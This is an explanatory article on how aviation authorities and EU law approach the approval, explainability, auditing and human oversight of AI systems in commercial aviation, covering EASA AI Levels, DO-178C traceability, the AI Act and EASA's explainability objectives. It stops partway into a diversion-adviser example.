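# Explainability, auditing and human oversight obligations for AI in commercial aviation

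## How is an aviation system approved, and why does AI make this harder?

Before any system that affects flight safety is used in commercial aviation, the organisation responsible must show an aviation authority that the system performs its intended function and that its failures stay within tolerable limits. AI must meet the same requirement, but this is hard to show for systems trained on data. Authorities have responded with three kinds of duties. Developers must be able to explain how a system produces its results, someone other than the developer must be able to check the evidence, and people must keep a stated degree of control over what the system does.

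Two authorities largely determine how aviation systems are approved. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, oversees airlines and runs US air traffic control. As of late 2026, most of what they have written specifically about AI is still guidance or proposals, which add to older, binding rules.

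### Who answers for what

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new aircraft type asks the authority to approve the design and, as the applicant, must supply the evidence. A supplier of new cockpit equipment can also be an applicant. The airline trains its crews and is responsible for keeping each aircraft fit to fly, while a maintenance organisation does the maintenance work and signs the aircraft back into service. Air traffic service providers are responsible for their own equipment, procedures and staff, and a 2017 EU regulation requires them to assess the safety of changes to any of these. The authority approves and inspects, but the organisation that holds an approval remains responsible.

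AI holds no responsibility of its own in this chain. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 2024 planning document without legal force, states that when automation takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for the task moves to the system's designer. For the same reason, the FAA will not call an AI-based system (one with at least one component that uses AI) a copilot or a crew member. A company that uses AI to write its certification documents is as responsible for them as if its engineers had written them.

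### Rules, accepted methods and one-off conditions

The binding requirements are broad. The central one for equipment on large aeroplanes is that the system must do what its maker intends, and that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely that failure must be. It does not specify how to show this, so authorities publish means of compliance, which are methods they will accept. Many of these refer to industry standards. An applicant may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is as good.

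When a new technology fits neither the rules nor the accepted methods, the authority can write a special condition, an extra requirement that binds one applicant for one product. The FAA also uses issue papers, which record a question on a particular project and how the FAA and the applicant settled it.

AI projects have so far depended largely on these one-off documents. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the agency was already applying its AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, and the FAA describes using issue papers for AI in avionics. A concept paper is only guidance, but its contents can become binding on a project through a special condition. General rules are still being developed. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly to carry the EU's AI Act into aviation. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More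 AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them as of September. A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to individual fields such as air operations and aerodromes.

### From the severity of a failure to the rigour of the work

Engineers begin a safety assessment by asking what would happen if a function were lost or gave wrong output. They sort each of these failure conditions into one of five categories. The usual targets for each category on large aeroplanes are listed below, along with the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously a component must be developed and checked.

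| Category | Typical effect | Usual probability target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Below 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Below 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | Below 10⁻³, as a reference figure | D |
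| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The top figure means less than one such failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of nonstop flying to log that many hours, so analysts calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and how those parts back each other up, rather than demonstrating it in flight. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰.

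That calculation works for hardware, which wears out or breaks at random. Software doesn't fail in these ways, and two copies of a program with the same mistake will fail together on the same input every time. EASA notes in its March 2024 concept paper, which gives guidance on machine-learning applications, that safety assessments do not assign software a reliability figure. They rely on disciplined development to make serious mistakes unlikely, and the DAL sets how rigorous that development must be.

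The DAL also depends on the kind of aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. It wants developers to gain experience with AI in such lower-risk settings first. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept no component at level A or B inside the AI part of an airborne system if the model learned from labelled examples. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is level D.

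### Following a requirement into the code

Suppose an aeroplane needs a landing-gear warning. The requirement reads: "Sound a warning when the aeroplane is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down." A software engineer turns it into a more exact one: set the warning to "on" if the measured height is less than 500 and the gear-locked signal is false, and otherwise set it to "off". A programmer then writes a single line:

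`warning = (height < 500) and not gear_locked`

Three tests check this requirement. The warning must sound at 499 feet with the gear unlocked. It must stay silent at 500 feet with the gear unlocked and at 499 feet with the gear locked.

An auditor can follow this path in both directions. Every requirement should lead to some code and at least one test, and every line of code should lead back to a requirement. A line without a requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something that nobody asked for. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, ties the depth of testing to the DAL. At level C the tests must run every statement, which any one of the three tests here would do. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false. At level A the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes all three tests.

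### Where the path ends in a neural network

If the warning is replaced with a camera and a neural network that reports whether the runway ahead is clear of vehicles, the top requirement is as easy to write as before. But nobody writes the next step down, which should state which features of an image count as a vehicle, at what distance and in what light. Instead, the developers show the network many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) until its answers mostly match the labels.

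In conventional engineering, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and justifies it with a reasoned explanation. According to the FAA, this chain breaks in a trained network, where the weights take the place of the lower-level requirements. There may be thousands of weights, each doing simple arithmetic that corresponds to nothing in the level above. Engineers can still trace the code and the chip back to the definition of the network, and ordinary methods are largely enough for this, but they cannot trace that definition back to a requirement such as "clear of vehicles".

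As a result, several familiar checks lose their value. The program does little except multiply and add, so a few images will run nearly every statement in it, and the coverage measures of DO-178C reveal almost nothing about what the weights contain. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers normally list the ways a component can go wrong and trace the effect of each on the aircraft, but the FAA warns that a trained model's abnormal behaviour may not even be identifiable. Errors are harder to fix in isolation too, since retraining may change the network's answers to images it used to get right, whereas a programmer can correct a single faulty line in conventional software.

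AI also fits poorly with the way safety assessments treat software. Once training ends, a fixed network is a program like any other, yet its developers judge it by its error rate. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent, excellent for most image recognition, still means one wrong answer in every thousand images, and a camera can supply many images a second. Successive images also resemble one another, so the errors may occur one after another.

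EASA and the FAA largely agree on why trained models are hard to approve. EASA (2026) wrote in a conference paper that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Its main answer is learning assurance, a body of evidence about the data and the training. The FAA points to heavy stress testing of the component, followed by additional tests of the system and the aircraft. It expects the existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for a trained model, but finds the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. On this view, the regulations already define what applicants must prove, but applicants lack an accepted way to prove it. EASA observed in 2023 that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants towards AI that reasons from an explicit store of knowledge, which avoids this problem.

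All of this concerns what the FAA calls learned AI, a model fixed before use. Learning AI, which keeps changing in service, is even harder to approve because the version in operation soon differs from the one an authority examined. The FAA treats it as a research topic that may need new regulations. EASA's current proposal does not permit learning during certified operations, the agency told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*.

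### EASA's AI Levels

The DAL measures how much harm a failure could do. EASA also grades AI-based systems by how much authority stays with the end user, meaning the pilot, controller or engineer who works with the system. This second scale builds on a model of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

| AI Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
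|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not applicable | Sorting recorded flight data for storage |
| 1A | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | Predicting an aircraft's climb rate for a controller |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change |
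| 2A | Decides or acts under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for an approach |
| 2B | Shares tasks and some decisions with the user, and can reallocate tasks as events unfold | Partial | A virtual copilot on a flight with reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to step in when alerted | Limited | A drone fleet under one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | A cargo drone that flies with nobody supervising |

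Levels 1A to 3B follow the EASA guidance of March 2024. The examples for Levels 1B to 3A also come from that guidance, while those for Levels 0, 1A and 3B are illustrations. Level 0 was added later and appears with Levels 1 to 3 in the paper that EASA presented in September 2026. EASA released its detailed guidance on Level 3 in June 2026 as a proposed text for comment.

A system's AI Level is set by the most it can do and stays the same throughout its life. EASA tells applicants who are unsure to assume the higher level. A low AI Level does not imply a low DAL. For example, a traffic detector that only marks other aircraft on a screen leaves every decision to the pilot, but if it misses an aircraft, the pilot may not look in that direction.

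### Explanation, checking and control

The runway camera example shows why the three duties should be treated separately. Explanation is information about how the system reached its result. EASA requires it to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing, which depend on the reader. A pilot on final approach might need to see which object set off the alert and how certain the system is. An accident investigator will want the recorded images and the model's internal values, and has months to study them.

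In an independent check, somebody with no stake in the result examines the evidence. An authority cannot do this from a demonstration. EASA's suggested questions for authorities cover what expertise, documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and which parts may call for an independent assessment.

Human control is the power to change what happens, by ignoring an alert, overriding an automatic manoeuvre or switching the system off. EASA's September paper counts training, alerting and recovery as part of the human role, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. A developer can meet any one of the duties of explainability, auditing and human control and fail the others. For example, a pilot may have an override but not know when to use it, or a system may pass a thorough audit without giving its user any explanation.

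### Where aviation uses AI in 2026

Trained models have been slow to reach the cockpit as certified equipment. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the Swiss company Daedalean hoped to certify a camera-based traffic detector for single pilots of small private aircraft by early 2025. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean, interviewed by Scerri, was still looking ahead to approval of what he called the first avionics to use machine learning. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In on First AI System Certifications*, expected alerting systems for runway overruns to come first, followed by traffic detection. In September 2026 EASA still described assistance to aircrew as under exploration and named no approved airborne system. According to Ryan, the cockpit tool among the finalists at EASA's AI conference that month helps crews compare options and leaves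 the decision to the pilot.

One apparent exception is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them to climb or descend. The FAA writes that its standards replaced the older scenario-based logic with "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". That phrase suggests a neural network trained on examples, and the core logic of ACAS X is nothing of the kind. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote down a probability model of how two aircraft move during an encounter, and put a cost on each bad outcome: very high for a near-collision, low for an unnecessary alert. A computer then worked out the best advice for every situation in the model by solving

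J(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

Here s is the present situation, a is a possible instruction to the pilot, C is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ follows. J is the lowest expected total cost from a given situation onward. The method, called dynamic programming, runs before the system enters service. The aircraft carries the results as a table of numbers that does not change in flight.

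ACAS X uses machine learning only in a loose sense. Its method is related to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but the designers supplied the model and the penalties themselves. A single entry in the table doesn't show the reason for it, but anyone can inspect the assumptions that produced it. Researchers have since trained neural networks to imitate such tables using less memory, and those networks have the traceability problem. ACAS X is therefore weak evidence that authorities already know how to approve a trained network.

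AI has more varied uses on the ground. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a 2025 presentation by Waller for the agency, lists visual inspection and troubleshooting in maintenance, assessment of trainee pilots, management of traffic flows, and detection of debris on runways. Waller does not specify how many of these uses are in routine service. Factories and airlines also compare readings from a real component with a computer model of it, and the FAA sees a role for AI in spotting differences that call for early maintenance.

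Safety offices have begun to try language models. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that drafts possible hazard scenarios from a large US collection of incident reports. The tool's developers classify it as Level 1A because an expert reviews every scenario before it enters any document used for certification. This review may also affect how much scrutiny the tool needs, since EASA proposes that a tool may go without formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool would need to be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

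## What does European law require of aviation AI?

As of December 2026, no EU regulation in force sets requirements specifically for a trained model on board an airliner. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains detailed requirements for high-risk AI, but most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation products. Instead, the European Commission, which adopts EU aviation regulations largely from EASA's drafts, must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules. EASA has published the first of two planned proposals. Until the Commission adopts rules based on them, a manufacturer must satisfy the general safety rules and whatever EASA demands for its project.

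### From the AI Act to the aviation rules

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the laws in Annex I and requires a third-party conformity assessment. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Section B contains laws for sectors with their own approval systems, including cars, trains and aviation.

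Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. Only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on trials, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws, still apply. This wording comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* prints beside the new one, applied even less of the Act to these systems. Neither version makes an aviation manufacturer directly responsible for meeting the Act's requirements on logging, transparency or human oversight.

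The Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, is the main EU law on aviation safety and the source of EASA's powers. Section B lists it only as far as it deals with the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft and their equipment, which is narrower than most summaries suggest. On a literal reading, a runway camera in a crewed airliner is not high-risk under Article 6(1), so there are no high-risk requirements for Article 2(2) to remove. The manufacturer's position is the same on a broader reading, because the high-risk requirements still do not apply to the camera directly.

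Article 108 of the AI Act adds nearly the same sentence to six articles of the Basic Regulation, which let the Commission make rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. When the Commission makes such rules for AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". The added sentence refers to safety components rather than high-risk systems, so it covers crewed aircraft despite the wording of Annex I.

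It is debatable how tightly this binds the Commission. Parliament and Council gave a much firmer instruction for machinery, which the Omnibus moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must ensure that its machinery rules reflect the relevant requirements. Those rules must also cover quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation clause has no deadline and refers only to Section 2.

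The recitals of the Omnibus point towards a stricter reading. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties. According to one, the laws in Section B are expected to incorporate, "in due course", requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. According to another, the Commission should respect the technical particularities of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities. The Commission can probably adapt a requirement to the conditions of flight, but it would struggle to justify leaving one out.

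### The requirements themselves

Chapter III, Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as three matters that bear directly on explanation, auditing and control:

- Logging: Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how it operates.
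- Transparency: Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its deployer (the organisation using it, such as an airline) to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions for use.
- Human oversight: Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a design that lets people monitor the system, understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

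Aviation rules could hardly copy these provisions word for word. The measures in Article 14 include a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A pilot can easily switch off a traffic detector, but a system that is flying an approach has no safe state to halt in unless a pilot or another system is ready to take over, so an aviation version has to specify the handover. Article 13 is also less specific than EASA's guidance, which treats the pilot, the engineer and the accident investigator as separate audiences for an explanation.

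### Will certified aviation AI need a CE mark?

Some suppliers describe the AI Act as applying more directly to aviation. In *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, iFactory tells prospective customers that all high-risk aviation AI will require CE marking and an EU declaration of conformity before deployment. A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets the EU product laws that require the mark.

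The AI Act's provisions on conformity assessment, declarations and CE marking do not apply to certified aviation products. These provisions are in Articles 43 to 48, and Article 2(2) does not list any of them among the articles that still apply. The Omnibus recital on civil aviation also preserves the sector's own conformity assessment. The maker of a certified traffic detector will therefore need EASA's approval, but no CE mark under the AI Act. Small drones in the lowest-risk category do carry a CE mark, but it comes from drone rules adopted in 2019 and is unrelated to AI.

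The claim does hold for some other software that airlines buy. A company that sells a high-risk recruitment tool must assess the tool's conformity, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, whatever industry the customer is in.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk AI were late. The proposal already included an amendment to the Basic Regulation, as the title of the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) shows. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

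Its most important effect on aviation was to add the clause from Article 108 to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, which deal with aircrew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Parliament and Council called this a technical correction, but it widened the Commission's duty considerably. Under the 2024 text, the Commission had to consider the AI Act when writing rules for an aircraft's equipment, but not for the airline that operates it.

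The Omnibus also moved the dates on which the high-risk requirements start to apply:

| Provisions | Original date | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 108 and the other amendments to sector laws | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 |

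The August 2028 date applies to products that the high-risk requirements cover directly, so it is not a deadline for avionics manufacturers. The last row matters most for aviation, because the Commission's duty to consider those requirements has already begun.

A new definition of "safety component" determines which systems that duty covers. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not qualify. A tool that predicts how many meals to load is clearly outside the definition. A tool that plans fuel-saving routes is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, but it qualifies if a wrong fuel figure could leave an aircraft short of fuel, because that failure would endanger people.

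Finally, Article 60a allows member states to permit trials of high-risk AI in Section B products under real-world conditions. A state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission of it, and each trial needs a plan agreed with the authority. Trials must also comply with aviation law, so a developer still needs the normal permissions for a test flight. If Annex I is read literally, the article mainly concerns drones.

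### Airline and airport uses that the Act covers directly

Airlines and airports also use AI for work that has little to do with flying, where they are in the same position as other businesses.

| Use | Does the AI Act apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector in a certified aircraft | No, except through future aviation rules | No date set |
| AI in a baggage scanner | No, except through future aviation security rules | No date set |
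| Screening job applicants; decisions on promotion or dismissal | Yes, as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Searching a terminal for faces on a watchlist | Yes, as high-risk, where other law permits it at all | 2 December 2027 |
| Customer service chatbot | Yes, with a duty to disclose that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |

The employment entry in Annex III covers recruitment, candidate screening, performance evaluation, promotion and termination, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Governance EU AI ACT Guide*. It also covers systems that allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A rostering program that assigns flights by predicted reliability would therefore fall under the entry, but one that applies only duty-time limits and seniority probably would not. In its summary of deployers' duties, the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that employers must inform affected workers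 and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use. A tool that grades trainee pilots may come under Annex III's entry on education and vocational training, even though aviation law governs the training itself.

The Act's Annex III entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a boarding gate that compares a passenger's face with the passport photo. It covers systems that search a crowd for matches. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law may waive this requirement for police and border control. The logs must also identify those people.

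The Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, but the ban does not cover cameras that watch pilots for signs of tiredness. Under one of the Act's recitals, fatigue counts as a physical state and not an emotion, and the detection of fatigue in professional pilots is given as an example.

European law treats security equipment much like aircraft equipment. DATUREX's *Art. 102 AI Act* reproduces a clause requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in its rules on security equipment. The clause applies to AI systems generally, not only to safety components.

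The duty to disclose chatbots is already in force. The European Commission says providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. Airlines must also support AI literacy among staff who use AI. The original text required a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus weakened this duty, and employers now need not guarantee any specific level.

### EASA's rulemaking task

The Commission's duty has little practical effect until aviation rules are drafted, which is the purpose of EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework in response to Chapter III, Section 2; the accepted methods and guidance to go with it; changes to the rules of the domains covered by Article 108; and changes to the rules of other domains, such as aerodromes. The terms predate the Omnibus,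 which has since brought aerodromes under the same legal duty as aircraft. EASA intends to amend 17 sets of rules, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

EASA published the general part on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The specifications set out what an organisation has to achieve, the acceptable means of compliance describe ways of achieving it, and the guidance material explains both. EASA wrote the text for all fields of aviation and left the links to each field's regulations for the second proposal.

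The two stages differ legally because EASA can adopt specifications and guidance by its own decision, but only the Commission can amend the regulations that impose duties on manufacturers, airlines and air traffic service providers. Even if EASA finalised the first proposal's detailed text on trustworthy AI, no regulation would require an airline to follow it.

The proposal covers models trained on data at AI Levels 1 and 2, which EASA describes as "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming" (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA told Halldale that it was deliberately limiting how critical an AI system may be at first. It did not specify the limit, but the rulemaking builds on the March 2024 guidance, which for now excludes levels A and B. The proposal also excludes learning in service, so developers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new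 version through a controlled and documented change, while the organisation using the model monitors its performance.

Much of the content applies Articles 8 to 15 to aviation. Organisations would have to define the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the range of input conditions in which the developer has shown the model works, and prove that their data represents it. They would also have to set measurable performance indicators and keep records that investigators can trace. EASA slides from November 2025 show staff reviewing the objectives of the earlier guidance one by one. For example, they kept the objective on environmental impact and moved over-reliance to the material on human factors.

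The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of the proposal's scope. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that might grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. The objection applies to the current proposal as well as to future autonomous aircraft, because the user has only partial authority at Level 2B. EASA's limit on criticality only partly addresses the objection, because a system below that limit could still make decisions that pilots think should be theirs.

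EASA's timetable for AI rules has slipped. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reproduces the original announcement, in which EASA promised a three-month consultation and a second proposal in 2026. Comments closed about a month later than planned, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. In an overview of its AI work for a conference that month, EASA listed the November 2025 proposal but no second proposal or final decision. EASA must still consult on the second proposal and send the Commission a formal opinion before the Commission can amend the regulations, so binding general rules are unlikely before 2028.

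### How guidance becomes binding on one project

EASA's most detailed statements on AI are its concept papers. Issue 02, published in March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and was the starting point for the rulemaking. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or facts. EASA's consultation page still lists it as a proposal. Neither paper is binding.

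A special condition makes a concept paper binding through the certification basis, the list of requirements that EASA sets when a company applies for approval of a new aircraft design. Most of these requirements come from published specifications. If the specifications lack an adequate safety standard for a novel feature, EASA must add a special condition intended to provide an equivalent level of safety.

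For the runway camera, EASA might write several Issue 02 objectives, such as those on the ODD and the independence of test data, into a special condition. Once that condition is part of the certification basis, the applicant must meet it to obtain approval. Objectives that EASA leaves out remain advice. EASA can reuse the wording when another company submits a similar system.

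## What must an aviation AI system explain, to whom and when?

EASA's Issue 02 lists 19 explainability objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19, that the agency could write into a special condition. The first nine concern development and post-operations explainability, which serves the engineers who build a system, the authorities that approve it and the investigators who examine it after an accident. The other ten concern operational explainability, which serves end users in any kind of work, not only flying.

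Their wording dates from March 2024 and, as of December 2026, is still only advisory on its own. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog commentary on Proposed Issue 03, reports that this newer draft keeps the same two audiences.

EASA has broadened its description of what an explanation is for. In 2024 operational explainability meant understandable information on how the system reached its results. EASA later told Halldale that, under the November 2025 proposal, explainability should help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. By September 2026 EASA was describing transparency and explainability together as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. This change is sensible because a pilot may gain more from knowing that the developers never tested a system on snow-covered runways than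 from an account of how it reached a particular answer.

### What engineers, authorities and investigators need

The first three objectives require the applicant to plan before picking a technique. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, it works out what each needs, and under EXP-03, it identifies and documents methods that meet those needs.

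A runway camera that uses AI to detect vehicles might have to be explained to the engineer who trains its network, a certification specialist at EASA and an accident investigator. Suppose most of the trucks in the training images were yellow. The engineer needs to know whether the network recognises vehicles by their shape or their colour. The specialist needs to see how the engineer ruled out colour. The investigator needs to know why the camera reported a clear runway at 07:14 on the morning of a collision.

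The question about paint concerns what the network has learned to respond to across all images, while the question about 07:14 concerns a single output. EASA wants applicants to state which of the two they are explaining, because one explanation can't replace the other. Even a hundred good explanations of individual alerts may not show how the network treats a grey truck in fog, and a general account of the network won't identify the part of the image that caused the error at 07:14. EASA expects explanations of the whole model to go mainly to specialists, while explanations of single outputs can be simple enough for end users as well.

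EASA refers applicants to Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report that surveys techniques of both kinds, for methods. The report presents its techniques, such as maps of the pixels that influenced an answer, as illustrations that mostly suit image recognition. ISO/IEC (2025) has since published a specification on explainability methods and when they apply, though it is not specific to aviation.

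According to EASA, development explanations should at least support three goals: a stronger link between inputs and outputs, the detection of bias left in the model, and the absence of unintended behaviour. An explanation alone cannot establish the third, because it may reveal one fault, such as a reliance on yellow paint, but miss another. EASA therefore makes learning assurance a precondition for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. It still asks for explanations because it accepts that learning assurance may not show how a complex network works internally.

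Objective EXP-01 covers people at any stage of the system's life, but EXP-02 refers only to needs that support development and learning assurance. An investigator's needs arise much later, and EASA addresses them mainly through EXP-09, on recording data.

The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, has proposed a stricter standard. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decision-making. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep neural networks, since nobody can follow their processing weight by weight. EASA would admit such a network if the learning assurance were sound and the applicant could meet the needs of each person on the list. The two disagree over whether an explanation must reproduce the model's processing or only answer people's questions about it. EASA's position seems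 more workable, but it depends heavily on the applicant compiling an honest list.

### How the demand changes with the AI Level

EASA expects development explainability at every AI Level from 1 to 3, with the effort depending mainly on how much harm a failure could do. For end users, the AI Level matters more, because as a system takes over decisions, people become less aware of the logic behind them and need explanations to make up for it.

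The table applies EASA's scale to a system that helps with diversions, in which an aircraft must land somewhere other than its destination. The middle column follows Issue 02, and the last column is an illustration.

| AI Level | Explanation the end user needs during operation | What a diversion system might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing beyond existing requirements for displays | Show weather and runway data for nearby airports |
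| 1B | Enough to support the user's own decision | Recommend one airport |
| 2A | Feedback on the system's decisions and actions, so that the user can cooperate with it | Set up the route and approach to the airport the crew has chosen |
| 2B | Reasons that support negotiation towards a shared goal | Propose an airport, argue for it and revise the plan if the crew objects |
| 3A | Enough to decide whether to override | Divert the aircraft and alert a remote supervisor |
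| 3B | None, because there is no end user | Divert an unsupervised cargo drone |

At Level 1A, the "existing requirements" are much stricter for cockpits than for control rooms. The specification for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, requires a flight deck design that prevents crew errors as far as possible and helps crews manage those that still occur. EASA acknowledges that the EU regulation on air traffic management has no comparable requirement for equipment. Providers' safety assessments of changes must cover the people involved, but a controller could still receive a Level 1A tool with no binding standard for how clearly it presents information.

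Level 2B requires the most from the explanation itself. A separate objective, HF-05, requires the system to identify a poor strategy in a complex situation and to propose and justify a better one, with its reasons available to the user. The system must also be able to act on a rejection. For example, if the crew of a diverting aircraft turns down an airport because it has no hospital nearby, the system must take that objection into account rather than repeat the fuel figures.

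Issue 02 only outlines Level 3. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, proposed Issue 03 adds "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only after an alert. The explanation then arrives with the alert, and the person receiving both was not following the flight. That person needs to learn the aircraft's situation first and then the system's reasons, possibly within seconds.

At Level 3B there is no end user, but other people still need explanations. For example, a controller who sees an unsupervised drone leave its route will want to know where it is going and why. The operational objectives do not apply because the controller isn't the drone's end user, and EXP-02 covers only needs connected with development, so the 2024 text may have a gap here.

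### What an end user should receive

EXP-10 requires the applicant to characterise the need for an explanation separately for each output that matters to the user's task. For example, a fuel figure may need only a source, whereas a recommendation to use a particular airport needs reasons. EXP-11 requires the explanation to be clear and unambiguous, which EASA interprets to mean that users perceive it correctly, understand it in the context of their task and can act on it.

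EXP-12 defines relevance by use. An explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests what it might contain:

- the goal behind the decision
- the assumptions and context of the training
- the usual way of reasoning, such as the weight given to each factor
- the circumstances that the system took into account
- any trade-off between safety, cost and operational needs
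- the sources of the data

Nobody could read all of this during an emergency, so EXP-13 requires the applicant to set the level of detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. EASA suggests that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail, and one who doesn't may want more. This could have the wrong effect, because a crew that trusts a system too much needs the detail that would expose an error but is the least likely to ask for it. Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the level of detail wherever the system allows customisation. A cautious designer would set a minimum level of detail that users could not switch off.

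EXP-15 covers the timing of explanations. For example, if a system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because lowered gear changes how the aircraft flies and an unexpected movement could startle them. Other explanations can come during or after the action. EXP-16 adds that users must be able to request an explanation, or more detail, when they need it.

Users learn part of the explanation in training, before the flight. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for this knowledge, which they later use to interpret the system's behaviour. A crew that already knows how a diversion adviser weighs runway length against flying time can understand a very short message. But if retraining changes how the adviser weighs these factors, the crew's knowledge is out of date, and they may confidently supply an explanation that was correct for the previous version.

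EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA also discusses trust, but an explanation can meet the objectives and still reduce trust, for example by reporting that the system has malfunctioned.

### A diversion with twenty minutes to decide, and with thirty seconds

Consider a Level 1B adviser in an airliner that is holding near its destination at 14:10, because a disabled aircraft is blocking the runway. The crew has enough fuel to wait until 14:30 and then divert to one of three airports, A, B or C. The adviser recommends B. With twenty minutes to decide, the crew might see this:

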